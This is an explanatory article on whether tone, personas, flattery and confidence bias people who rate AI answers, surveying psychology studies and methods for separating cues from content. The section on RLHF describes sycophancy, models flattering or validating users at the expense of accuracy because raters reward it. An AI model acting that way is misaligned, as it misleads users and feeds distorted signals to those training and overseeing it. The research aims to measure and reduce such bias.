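# Do personas, tone and other non-evidentiary cues bias human raters of AI outputs?

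## Which cues are not evidence, and why might they sway a judgement anyway?

Developers learn much of what they know about the quality of an AI system from people who read and judge its answers. Companies pay people to compare answers and then train models on the results, and public websites rank models by visitors' votes. Users make the same kind of judgement privately when they decide whether to believe a chatbot. An answer may be warm or curt, confident or hesitant, written as plain text or spoken by a synthetic voice. A *non-evidentiary cue* is a feature of an answer, or of its presentation, that gives no information about the quality being judged. Researchers want to know whether such cues change judgements anyway, and by how much. Psychologists studied the question with lecturers and desktop computers long before chatbots existed. Courts face a version of it when a support dog sits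 beside a witness, and lawyers call the risk unfair prejudice.

### One answer in two manners

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. A flat reply might be "About eight minutes and twenty seconds." A warm one might be "What a great question! It takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds. I hope that helps, and do ask if you're curious about anything else!" A *rater* is anyone who scores or compares AI outputs, whether a paid annotator, an expert, a volunteer voter or a user. A rater marking these two replies for accuracy has no reason to mark them differently, because they make the same factual claim. If both had given the figure as eighteen minutes, the warm reply would be just as wrong as the flat one.

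Tone can become evidence when raters are asked a different question. If they are asked which reply they would rather receive, one rater may pick the warm reply and another may pick the flat one because the exclamation marks are tiresome. Neither is mistaken, because each is reporting their own taste. Asking "Which reply is more helpful?" falls somewhere in between, since encouragement may help a nervous ten-year-old but only delay an engineer who wants the number. No list of non-evidentiary cues therefore holds for every purpose, and anyone who claims that warmth biases raters has to state what question the raters were answering.

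In practice, raters are often asked a vague question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies for "quality", and deliberately did not tell them what quality meant. When two students judged the same pair, they made the same choice (first reply, second reply or no preference) 59 per cent of the time. Each student also scored the same replies individually, from 1 to 5, at a different time. The preference implied by those scores matched the student's direct choice in only 60 per cent of cases, or 88 per cent if a tie in one format counts as compatible with either choice in the other. When "quality" has no fixed meaning, a rater who scores a warm reply higher cannot be shown to have made an error, because that would require a narrower question with an answer that someone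 can check.

### Irrelevant cues and weakly informative ones

The colour of a chat window is unrelated to whether the text inside it is true, but a speaker's confidence is often a useful clue, because people tend to sound surer about things they know. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, sounding sure on 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Then 90 per cent of the confident answers are right (72 of 80), compared with 40 per cent of the hesitant ones (8 of 20). A listener who cannot check the answers has good reason to trust the confident ones more.

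Another adviser might also get 80 answers right but sound sure every time. A listener who still relies on tone expects 90 per cent and gets 80, because a sure tone no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This can easily happen with AI systems, because the developer has a large say in how a model sounds. The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a developer or operator gives a model before the conversation, and users seldom see it. A few lines in it can change the model's *persona*, the consistent character it presents, without adding any knowledge.

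Let Y be the quality being judged (say, whether a claim is true), X the content of the answer and C the cue. The cue is irrelevant if P(Y | C) = P(Y), meaning that knowing the cue doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. It is weakly informative if P(Y | C) differs from P(Y). Even then, P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | X) for a rater who has checked the content thoroughly, because they already know whether it is right and learn nothing more from the tone. A rater who has found the error in a confident answer and still scores it higher for accuracy than a hesitant answer with the same error is therefore biased, whatever the general link between confidence and truth. A rater who could not check the content and relied on confidence may have made a reasonable judgement, even if it turned out to be wrong.

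### How ratings reach the model

Developers can ask raters to score a single answer, as in the 1-to-5 task above, or to make a *preference comparison*, which means choosing the better of two answers, usually without having to give a reason. Most developers now train on comparisons because they believe people make them more reliably, although Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that raters agree more in that format. Comparisons are quick, but they don't record the rater's reasons. A vote for the warm reply about sunlight looks the same in the data whether the rater liked the greeting, thought the figure was more accurate or clicked at random.

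These votes then enter training through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the standard sequence, developers fine-tune a language model on examples, collect human preferences between alternative answers, and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores an answer by predicting how people would rate it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In the usual formulation, if two answers score a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), and developers fit the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time, the best-fitting score for the warmer answer is about 0.4 higher, and training rewards that difference exactly as it would reward a 0.4 gain from better accuracy. Cheng (2025) sees such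 an incentive behind *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement: people like validation, so training on their preferences favours it.

Psychologists have several explanations for why people who mean to judge substance also respond to manner. These explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. If liking a speaker influences every more specific judgement, telling raters to focus on accuracy may achieve little. If raters use manner as a shortcut because checking is hard, more time or better tools should help. If raters are being polite to a machine, collecting their ratings somewhere else might be enough.

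### The halo effect

The *halo effect* is the tendency of one favourable impression to raise judgements of unrelated qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that the name covered a weak phenomenon and a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone or something assume that the traits they know nothing about are good as well. For example, a user who enjoys a friendly chatbot might presume that it is also good at chemistry. In the strong form, liking alters people's judgement of things they can see for themselves, as when a rater marks up the accuracy of a visibly faulty paragraph because it is friendly.

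Correlations cannot show that liking someone changes how we judge their other traits. If people rate pleasant colleagues as better looking, pleasant people may really be better looking on average, as Nisbett and Wilson noted. They therefore ran an experiment in which a Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a fairly strong accent, recorded two interviews of about seven minutes, answering the same questions about teaching in each. He was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because students could not otherwise be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one of the recordings, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent.

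The warm guise raised the instructor's average liking rating from 3.18 to 5.48 on an eight-point scale. Most students who saw him act warm also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw him act cold found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but an overwhelming majority of the cold group disliked it.

One objection is that he may have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the recordings without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. That check is convincing for his face and gestures, but silent recordings can't show whether his accent changed, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that he might have spoken less harshly in the warm role.

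The students were unaware of this effect. When asked whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said no. The experimenters asked a separate group whether the influence had run the other way, and the students in that group who had seen the cold instructor said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This is nearly the opposite of what the experiment had arranged. Most students kept to their denials when the experimenters questioned them closely afterwards, some of them heatedly. A rater's sincere assurance that they ignored the tone of an AI answer is therefore weak evidence that they did.

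The experiment is an imperfect comparison for the rating of AI answers. The warm and cold instructors differed in what they said about teaching as well as in how they said it, so a student who preferred one as a teacher was responding to real information. There is also no correct answer to whether an accent is appealing. An earlier experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall (1974), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer because participants judged a piece of writing. Male students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, and the gap was widest when the essay was poor.

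Later experimenters extended the finding to teaching. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people led to expect a warm lecturer judged him to be a more effective teacher, and more sociable and humane, than people led to expect a cold one. Whether they believed he was a professor of social psychology or of physical education made no difference. Attractiveness can also sway judgements of other traits. According to the literature review in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, people in eleven regions of the world judged more attractive faces to be more intelligent and trustworthy. As the paper's title indicates, though, perceptions of academic malpractice did not always show this bias.

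### Easy cues and costly checking

Around 1980, social psychologists developed two models of persuasion based on the idea that thinking takes effort. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, a person can form an opinion by a central route, weighing the arguments, or by a peripheral route, relying on a simple cue that accompanies the message, such as how expert the speaker seems. The more willing and able someone is to think about the message, the more they tend to use the central route, as when they have a stake in the outcome, relevant knowledge and no distractions.

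Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* is similar, with three differences that matter for rating. In this model, the shortcuts are learned rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long argument is a strong one", and people put in effort only until they feel as confident as the task seems to require. Both kinds of thinking can also happen at once, so a rule of thumb can affect how someone reads ambiguous evidence even while they are trying to be thorough.

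Rating AI answers invites shortcuts. A person comparing two replies about contract law can see in seconds which has the tidier layout and the surer tone, but might need an hour to find out which is correct. Under both models, tone should matter most when raters lack the relevant knowledge or time, and when an answer's errors are hard to find. Shortcuts can also count against the AI. Some people mark an answer down merely because a computer produced it, a reaction researchers call the negative machine heuristic. Earlier work summarised in *The Role of Negative Perfectionism*, a study of human-resources managers, suggests that halo effects diminish when people think slowly and thoroughly.

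The "Dr Fox" lecture, which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported in 1973, is the best-known demonstration that a speaker's manner can make up for a lack of substance. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, gave him an impressive but fictitious biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as a mix of double talk, false logic, contradictions, irrelevant humour and references to unrelated topics. Across three sessions, 55 people saw the hour-long lecture and had half an hour for discussion. They included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In a questionnaire afterwards they rated the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense. Knight (1977) adds in *The Dr. Fox Effect*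 that favourable responses outnumbered unfavourable ones at every session.

The 1973 study was seriously limited because it had no control group. Nobody heard the same nonsense in a monotone, or a sound lecture delivered with the same charm. The study also didn't test the actor's delivery, jokes and invented credentials separately. It shows that an expert audience can fail to notice that a talk is empty, but it doesn't establish how much the actor's manner contributed.

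Later experiments added the missing comparisons. In one, whose abstract the magazine Discover reprinted, 207 students watched lectures that varied in how much content they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. The students gave the seductive lectures higher ratings and also scored better on the test after them, so a lively delivery apparently helped them learn and was to that extent a real merit. But ratings rose and fell with the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. Knight reports the same outcome in a 1976 follow-up by Reed Williams and John Ware, with three levels of content and two of expressiveness, where ratings of the expressive lectures reflected neither what the lecturer had covered nor what the students had learned.

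If a pleasant manner added half a point to every score, raters would still rank equally pleasant lecturers correctly. But if it made raters less sensitive to content, that ranking would become less informative, even though none of the lecturers had an unfair advantage. A study of AI answers that reports only the average boost from a warm or confident tone can miss this loss of sensitivity.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several new samples of students and tested the main rival explanations one at a time. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they dropped the introduction that presented the actor as a world authority, reversed the wording of the questions in case people simply like to agree, warned some students about that tendency, and showed the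 lecture to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed favourable throughout. They then asked students whether they had learned anything, a question the 1973 questionnaire lacked, and almost all said that they had not.

So the good ratings are reproducible, but the conclusion that Naftulin and his colleagues drew from them, that satisfied students may wrongly believe they have learned, did not hold up. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, accordingly lists the result as "mixed". The wording of the question also matters, because an audience watching the same film can be right to call the talk stimulating, wrong to call it clear, and right to report having learned nothing. The lecture is better known than these distinctions. Kurtz reports that when the researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper,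 48 replied, and five of those had watched the footage.

### Computers as social partners

The remaining explanation is specific to machines. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people apply the same social rules to computers and other media as they do to one another. Researchers usually call this idea *computers are social actors*. Its proponents thought the response was automatic, a habit from an evolutionary past in which anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human. They did not claim that users believe computers have feelings. Clifford Nass later listed, in Communications of the ACM, the features he expected to trigger the response, including language, a voice, a face, signs of emotion, attention to the user and a role that people normally fill, such as teacher. A modern chatbot has several of these by default.

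The classic test concerns politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the verdict than when a third party does. Nass's group published a first version of the experiment in 1994, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported two studies of it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. Each participant worked with a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture and then a 12-question test. The screen then showed every participant the same score, eight correct answers, along with praise for the computer's own tutoring. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "competent", "helpful" and "friendly". Some typed their ratings into the same computer, some used an identical machine in another room, and a third group used pencil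 and paper. The on-screen text contained no "I", no names and no hint of emotion.

Ratings averaged 5.6 when students gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they gave them on another computer in the next room, with ten Stanford undergraduates in each group. Nass recalled in Communications of the ACM that participants in these experiments firmly denied having been polite to a machine. The two conditions correspond fairly closely to ways of rating AI outputs. A thumbs-up button inside a chat window resembles the same-computer condition, and a separate annotation page resembles the other.

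Heyselaar failed to replicate this result. She followed the original scripts with 132 participants in the Netherlands and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. The original gap was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is enormous for an effect of politeness, and a study with ten people per group can only reach statistical significance if the observed gap happens to be very large. The replication rules out an effect of that size, but it could have missed a true effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Heyselaar thinks that people treat a machine socially while it is new to them and stop once it is familiar. She also concedes that participants who assume all computers are connected may have been polite on both machines.

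Whether this carries over to chatbots is unsettled. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, researchers who knew of the failed replication still expected the theory to hold for chatbots, because they are new and give far richer social signals than a 1990s desktop. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not a finding. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a proposed revision of the theory, in which users with experience develop separate habits for dealing with machines instead of applying the ones they learned with people. Even in the earlier period, people did not treat machines exactly as they treated other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to impress an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer.

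Flattery can sway people even when they know it is empty. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a game in which a computer tried to guess the animal they were thinking of. After a wrong guess, the player typed in a new question to improve the program. Some players then saw praise for their contributions that they believed was sincere, others saw praise that they knew was unrelated to what they had written, and the rest got generic feedback. Compared with the generic-feedback group, players who received empty praise felt better, thought they had done better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much as the sincerely praised players did. This is about as clear a case of a non-evidentiary cue as the early literature offers, because the players knew the praise did not depend on their work, though each group had only about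 14 people.

Attempts to repeat it have had uneven results. Miura and Nittono, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, used the same game with Japanese students, told them that the feedback was random, and analysed the answers of 50. Praise left the players calmer but did not make them like the computer more. Its average likability was 4.61 on a seven-point scale, against 4.58 with no message. The flattered group also rated the computer's performance lowest on average, though the differences between groups were well within chance. Criticism did lower liking, to 3.69. Their review of earlier work cites a 2004 experiment by Johnson and colleagues, in which flattery raised experienced users' ratings of the computer's performance without making them like it more, and a 2008 study by Lee, in which people trusted a flattering computer more but were no readier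 to take its advice. Flattery improved mood in most of these studies, but its effect on judgements of the computer was inconsistent.

Praise can also lower people's ratings of a computer. In a quiz experiment with 72 students, Miura and Nittono had the computer compliment some of them after both right and wrong answers. Those students rated the computer lower on traits such as responsibility and good sense than students who received no compliments (3.52 against 4.11). Some said afterwards that the feedback was hard to believe or had made them angry, and Miura and Nittono suspected that the students had taken it for sarcasm.

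## How can a study separate the effect of a cue from the effect of content?

To test whether warmth biases raters, a researcher could ask a chatbot for a neutral answer and a warm answer to the same question, then compare the scores people give them. But asking for a different tone often changes what the answer says, so raters who prefer the warm version may like its friendliness or an extra example that came with it. Experimenters have several ways to separate manner from content, and a good study usually needs more than one.

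### A new tone often brings new content

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden system prompts to vary *assertiveness*, which is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true. The prompts also changed the content of the answers. Asked how to make sloe gin with no special prompt, a model called Command 52B produced a recipe that involved pricking the sloes and putting them in a jar with the gin. When the prompt called for an authoritative tone, the recipe involved boiling the berries with sugar and water. When it called for a cautious, uncertain tone, the answer contained a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Across all the questions, the request for uncertainty raised the share of answers that raters marked as refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. Raters who scored an uncertain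 answer lower may therefore have been reacting to its missing content rather than its tone.

Training can have a similar side effect. Models trained to be warmer also make more mistakes, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

Sorting existing answers by tone doesn't solve the problem either. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, imagine a collection of texts in which the negative ones happen to contain more typos. Anyone who compares the average scores of positive and negative texts will measure the effect of typos along with the effect of sentiment. The quantity a researcher wants is

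effect of tone = average of [score of the warm version − score of the neutral version],

where the two versions of each answer are identical in every other respect. Perfect pairs of this kind rarely exist, so researchers have to build approximate ones.

### One speaker, two guises

Linguists faced this problem when they studied accents. If listeners think one speaker sounds more intelligent than another, the reason could be the accent, the voice or the words. In 1960 Wallace Lambert and three colleagues in Canada introduced the *matched-guise test*, in which the same person speaks in both languages or accents.

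Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, quotes the procedure that Lambert's team used. The team translated a passage of philosophical French prose into English and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Each reading lasted about two and a half minutes. Two other men supplied filler recordings. Listeners heard all ten recordings, alternating between French and English, with each bilingual man's two readings as far apart as possible. They believed they were hearing ten different men. Since the speaker and the message stayed the same, Lambert's team could attribute a difference between one man's two sets of ratings to the language he spoke. Both English and French Canadian listeners rated the bilingual men more favourably in their English recordings.

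Soukup doubts that studies need to hide the speaker's identity from listeners. While piloting a study in Oman, she played a man recordings of his aunt without telling him who was speaking. He recognised her but still rated her as much less educated, though a little more likeable, when she spoke Baluchi than when she spoke Arabic. Soukup also points out that Lambert's team offered no direct evidence that their listeners were fooled.

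Whether a study should hide from raters that they are judging two versions of the same AI answer depends on what it asks them. Raters can openly compare the versions if the question is which they would rather read. But if they are scoring accuracy and see both versions side by side, they may notice that the claims match and give them equal marks. They might have trusted the warm version more if they had seen it alone, as users normally would.

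### Building same-content pairs

The cleanest comparisons keep the text the same and put the cue outside it. For example, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) showed some participants a message with a label saying AI had helped write it, and showed others the same message without the label. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the label.

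Tone is harder to isolate because it is part of the wording, so researchers usually start with one answer and have a language model rewrite it in a different tone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how warmth affects reliance on a chatbot, used a neutral chatbot to produce a right answer and a wrong answer to each question. A second chatbot then rewrote these in a warm style with emojis. The researchers also trimmed words and links so that right and wrong answers had a similar structure. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong answer, and every participant who got a wrong answer to that question got the same one.

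The instructions to the rewriting model affect both how well the content is preserved and which version of the cue is tested. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* told the model to preserve every factual detail, avoid new bullet points and emojis, and keep the length close to the original. Its instructions also defined warmth as including empathy for the user's situation, reassurance, validation of feelings and an informal style. If another study uses emojis to convey warmth, its results may not hold for reassurance. Researchers can address this by testing several versions of the cue and checking whether they have similar effects.

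Even when two versions of an output differ only in the cue, showing them in a fixed order can give a misleading result. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), participants always saw AI explanations in a neutral tone first, then the same explanations in another tone, for the same tasks. Anyone who changed their mind the second time might have been responding to the tone, to a second reading of the argument or to extra time to think. Showing half the participants the neutral version second would have let the researchers separate these possibilities.

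### Finding the errors in a rewrite

A rewriting model can follow its instructions and still make unrequested changes, so one safeguard is to have people compare the rewrites with the originals. For *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which studies AI systems that grade other AI systems, two people independently checked whether each sampled rewrite contained the intended superficial feature while staying faithful to the original, and whether the answer that was better before would still be better on substance. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which also studies AI judges, six computer science graduate students compared 500 edited answers with their originals on five-point scales, with three students rating each pair.

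These checks can catch a bad rewrite, but they are slightly circular in a study of human bias. If warmth makes people overlook a lost detail, the people who inspect the warm rewrites may overlook it too. Checking each version against a list of facts would be safer than asking whether the versions seem equal in quality.

Reber and colleagues propose a statistical correction called RATE. A language model rewrites an answer so that it has the opposite value of the feature under study, then rewrites the result to restore the original value. The researcher discards the original answer and compares the scores of the two rewrites. If the model always tidies the grammar when it rewrites, it tidies both versions, so the tidying doesn't contribute to the difference between their scores.

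They demonstrated the method by estimating the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model gave one such review, beginning "It wsa great", a score of −7.6. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing those two scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin "It was great", the score remained −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double rewrite kept giving estimates near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the simpler methods' estimates became increasingly inaccurate.

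The proof that RATE works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Spelling corrections probably meet the first assumption, but other changes may not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to make pairs of answers that were meant to differ in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and showed 100 pairs of each kind to human raters. In their example of added length, the shorter version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A rater who prefers the longer version may want that information rather than the extra words. Rewriting twice can't remove this problem if the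 model adds details whenever it lengthens a text and deletes them whenever it shortens one.

Adding a cue may also have a larger or smaller effect than removing it. For example, answers that start out warm may deal with different subjects from those that start out curt, so making a curt answer warm may raise its score more than making a warm answer curt would lower it. Reber and colleagues therefore calculate the two effects separately before averaging them.

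### Comparing a cue with a harmless rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared the effect of changing a cue with the effect of paraphrasing. A language model switched its answer 14.9 per cent of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1 per cent of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. They then applied this comparison to an earlier study that had reported effects of patient demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method could still detect bias, since it found clear gender bias in a task where the model matched biographies to occupations.

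These experiments tested models, but human raters are inconsistent too. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often contradicted their own earlier judgements of the same replies. A study that counts how often raters change their verdict after a change of tone therefore needs a third version, reworded to a similar extent but still neutral. This matters less when the researcher compares average scores, because random inconsistency raises scores about as often as it lowers them. It makes an average less precise without shifting it in favour of warmth. A neutral paraphrase is still useful with averages, because a rewording can shift them if it happens to make the text clearer.

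Statistical adjustment can remove some of the remaining differences. Researchers can represent each text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and hold those numbers constant while estimating the effect of tone. But as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains, a good embedding also encodes the tone, so holding it constant removes the difference under study. The paper therefore removes the information about tone from the embedding before making the adjustment. No calculation can separate two features that always occur together, so if every warm answer in a study is also longer, the researcher needs to add some short warm ones.

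### Assigning raters and crossing tone with correctness

Carefully matched versions of an answer are of little use if different kinds of people rate each one. Users who choose a friendly persona, for example, may already be more trusting than those who choose a blunt one. If a computer randomly assigns each rater a persona, the groups differ only by chance in age, expertise, mood and every other trait. Random assignment doesn't remove differences in content, because if the warm version includes an extra example, everyone in the warm group still reads it.

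A researcher can also show every rater both tones, using different questions for each. Comparing each rater's scores across the two tones removes much of the variation between strict and generous raters, so the study needs fewer raters. But raters may notice that the tone keeps changing and guess the purpose. The study also needs a range of questions, because a warm answer about insomnia may get high ratings for reasons that don't apply to tax law, and recruiting more people to rate that one answer wouldn't reveal this.

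The questions also need to be hard enough, because an assistant's manner is unlikely to mislead people who already know the answer. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers wrote 30 two-choice questions and tested them on people beforehand. On average, people got 47 per cent right, though results for single questions ranged from 19 to 88 per cent.

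In a *factorial design*, researchers combine every level of one feature with every level of another. The simplest useful version here has four conditions: right and neutral, right and warm, wrong and neutral, wrong and warm. *The Decision to Verify* crosses warmth with correctness in this way. Researchers can then see whether warmth raises trust in all answers or mainly in wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) uses a larger version that crosses correctness with displayed confidence (high or low), three topics and four ways of displaying confidence, giving 48 combinations.

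Factorial studies can also reveal effects that an average would hide. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied whether a chatbot was warm and whether it tailored its answers to the user's context. Warmth alone lowered the study's persuasion measure by 7.7 points, and tailoring alone lowered it by 7.6. But neither had a significant effect when averaged over the levels of the other, because the effect of warmth depended on whether the answers were tailored. A study that tested warmth only on generic answers would have reported that it makes a chatbot less persuasive, which would not have held for tailored answers.

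### Checks on the raters

A *manipulation check* tests whether people noticed the feature the researchers meant to vary. Without one, a finding that warmth had no effect might only mean that the "warm" answers didn't seem warm. The check can also expose an unwanted overlap between features. Participants in *Personalized to Persuade* found tailored answers warmer even when the researchers had kept the tone neutral, so part of any effect of tailoring might be due to warmth. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that simply worded answers tended to come across as less assertive.

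Some researchers exclude participants who fail the check. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of chatbots that used African American English or queer slang, participants passed only if they said that one chatbot "definitely" used the style and the other did so "not at all". This strict rule ensures that everyone in the analysis perceived the difference. But if inattentive people fail more often in one condition, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, despite random assignment. Researchers can report the results with and without the exclusions to show whether the rule changes them.

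An *attention check* tests whether people are doing the task at all. A question that says "select option three" is easy to recognise as a check, so *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used very easy questions that resembled the real ones, and participants got 96 per cent of them right. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97 per cent of the time, so most were clearly reading. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although a statement doesn't become false by appearing under the wrong question. Attentive raters can evidently let one fault affect how they judge something else, as the halo effect would predict.

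It helps to ask different people different questions. Hosking and colleagues had one group score overall quality, a second check for a list of errors, and a third rate assertiveness and complexity. No one could take part in more than one kind of task. The error-checkers also gave an overall score, and their scores were more closely related to the listed errors than those of people who had never seen the list. This suggests that the list changed what raters valued.

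*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before collecting data. It stops researchers from choosing the measure after seeing which one worked, though it doesn't improve a poor design. If warmth has no effect and a researcher tests it on ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reader who sees only that result can't know that the other tests were run. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* specified in advance which questions would be averaged to measure warmth, and planned a separate comparison of the labelled and unlabelled versions for each type of message.

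### Comparing raters with a reference

Sometimes nobody can hold the content fixed, as when a researcher wants to study the answers that a persona naturally produces. It is still possible to measure how much the content changed and allow for it. A *reference rating* is a careful expert judgement or a known correct answer against which researchers compare ordinary raters. For answers in a style s:

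bias in style s = error rate reported by raters − error rate found by experts

cue effect = bias in the altered style − bias in the baseline style

In an invented example, raters report errors in 10 per cent of neutral answers and experts find them in 20 per cent. The bias is −10 percentage points, so raters miss errors even without the cue. For warm answers, raters report 8 per cent and experts find 25 per cent, so the bias is −17 points. The cue effect is the difference between the two biases, −17 − (−10) = −7 points. The warm answers contain more errors than the neutral ones, but someone who looked only at the raters' reports would conclude that they contain slightly fewer, by two points.

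The formula can also show that a cue had no effect on the raters' bias. If the experts had found errors in 18 per cent of the warm answers, the bias would have been −10 points in both styles and the cue effect would have been zero. The raters would have reported fewer errors in warm answers because those answers contained fewer.

Hosking and colleagues compared raters with experts in this way in their assertiveness experiment. The researchers served as the experts and acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. If confident or friendly prose leads experts to miss the same errors as other raters, the subtraction hides the bias. A study can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers.

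Expert time is also expensive, which limits sample size and therefore precision. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style if the answers were spread evenly over their five styles. If experts find errors in 20 per cent of 60 answers, the standard error is about five points, and the standard error of the difference between two styles is about seven. A cue effect of six or seven points could then easily be due to which answers the experts checked. Having raters and experts judge the same answers removes some of this noise.

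### Leniency and discrimination

An error rate also doesn't show which answers the raters flagged. If 20 answers out of 100 are wrong and a rater flags 20 of the correct ones instead, the bias in the formula is zero. A researcher who has a reference for each answer can address this problem with *signal detection theory*.

The researcher counts how often raters accept true answers (hits) and how often they accept false ones (false alarms). As *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains, people may accept many false statements because they can't tell true from false, or because they lean towards calling everything true. The theory treats each answer as giving the rater an impression of truth that varies in strength, and assumes that the rater accepts any answer above some threshold. In its simplest version:

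d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. The quantity d′ measures *discrimination*, or how far apart true and false answers seem to the rater. The *criterion* c describes the rater's threshold for answering "true". As in *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a negative value means a lean towards answering "true".

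The figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Warm tone, raters more lenient | 95% | 45% | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| Warm tone, discrimination falls | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

If raters accept 95 per cent of true answers and 45 per cent of false ones when the tone is warm, the tone has made them more lenient towards both but has hardly affected their ability to tell true from false. If they accept 90 per cent of true answers and 50 per cent of false ones, they are accepting more false answers but no more true ones, and discrimination falls by almost a third.

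Leniency still lowers accuracy. If half the answers are true, raters judge 80 per cent of them correctly with the neutral tone, 75 per cent when they become more lenient and 70 per cent when their discrimination falls. But leniency may be easier to correct, for example by asking raters to apply a stricter standard. When raters have become worse at telling true answers from false ones, a stricter standard leads them to reject more of both. The expressive lectures in the Dr Fox experiments reduced discrimination, as ratings no longer reflected how much the lecturer had covered.

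A study that uses only false answers can't show whether a cue makes raters worse at telling true answers from false ones or only more lenient. Suppose it finds that warmth raises acceptance of false answers from 30 to 50 per cent. If raters would have accepted 90 per cent of true answers in both tones, discrimination (d′) has fallen from 1.81 to 1.28. If warmth would have raised acceptance of true answers from 90 to about 96.5 per cent, d′ is still 1.81 and raters have only become more lenient. A study that uses only true answers has the same problem. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI was always right. This let the researchers study confidence and detail without differences in accuracy affecting the results, but it also meant that the task could not show whether a confident tone makes people believe false answers more readily.

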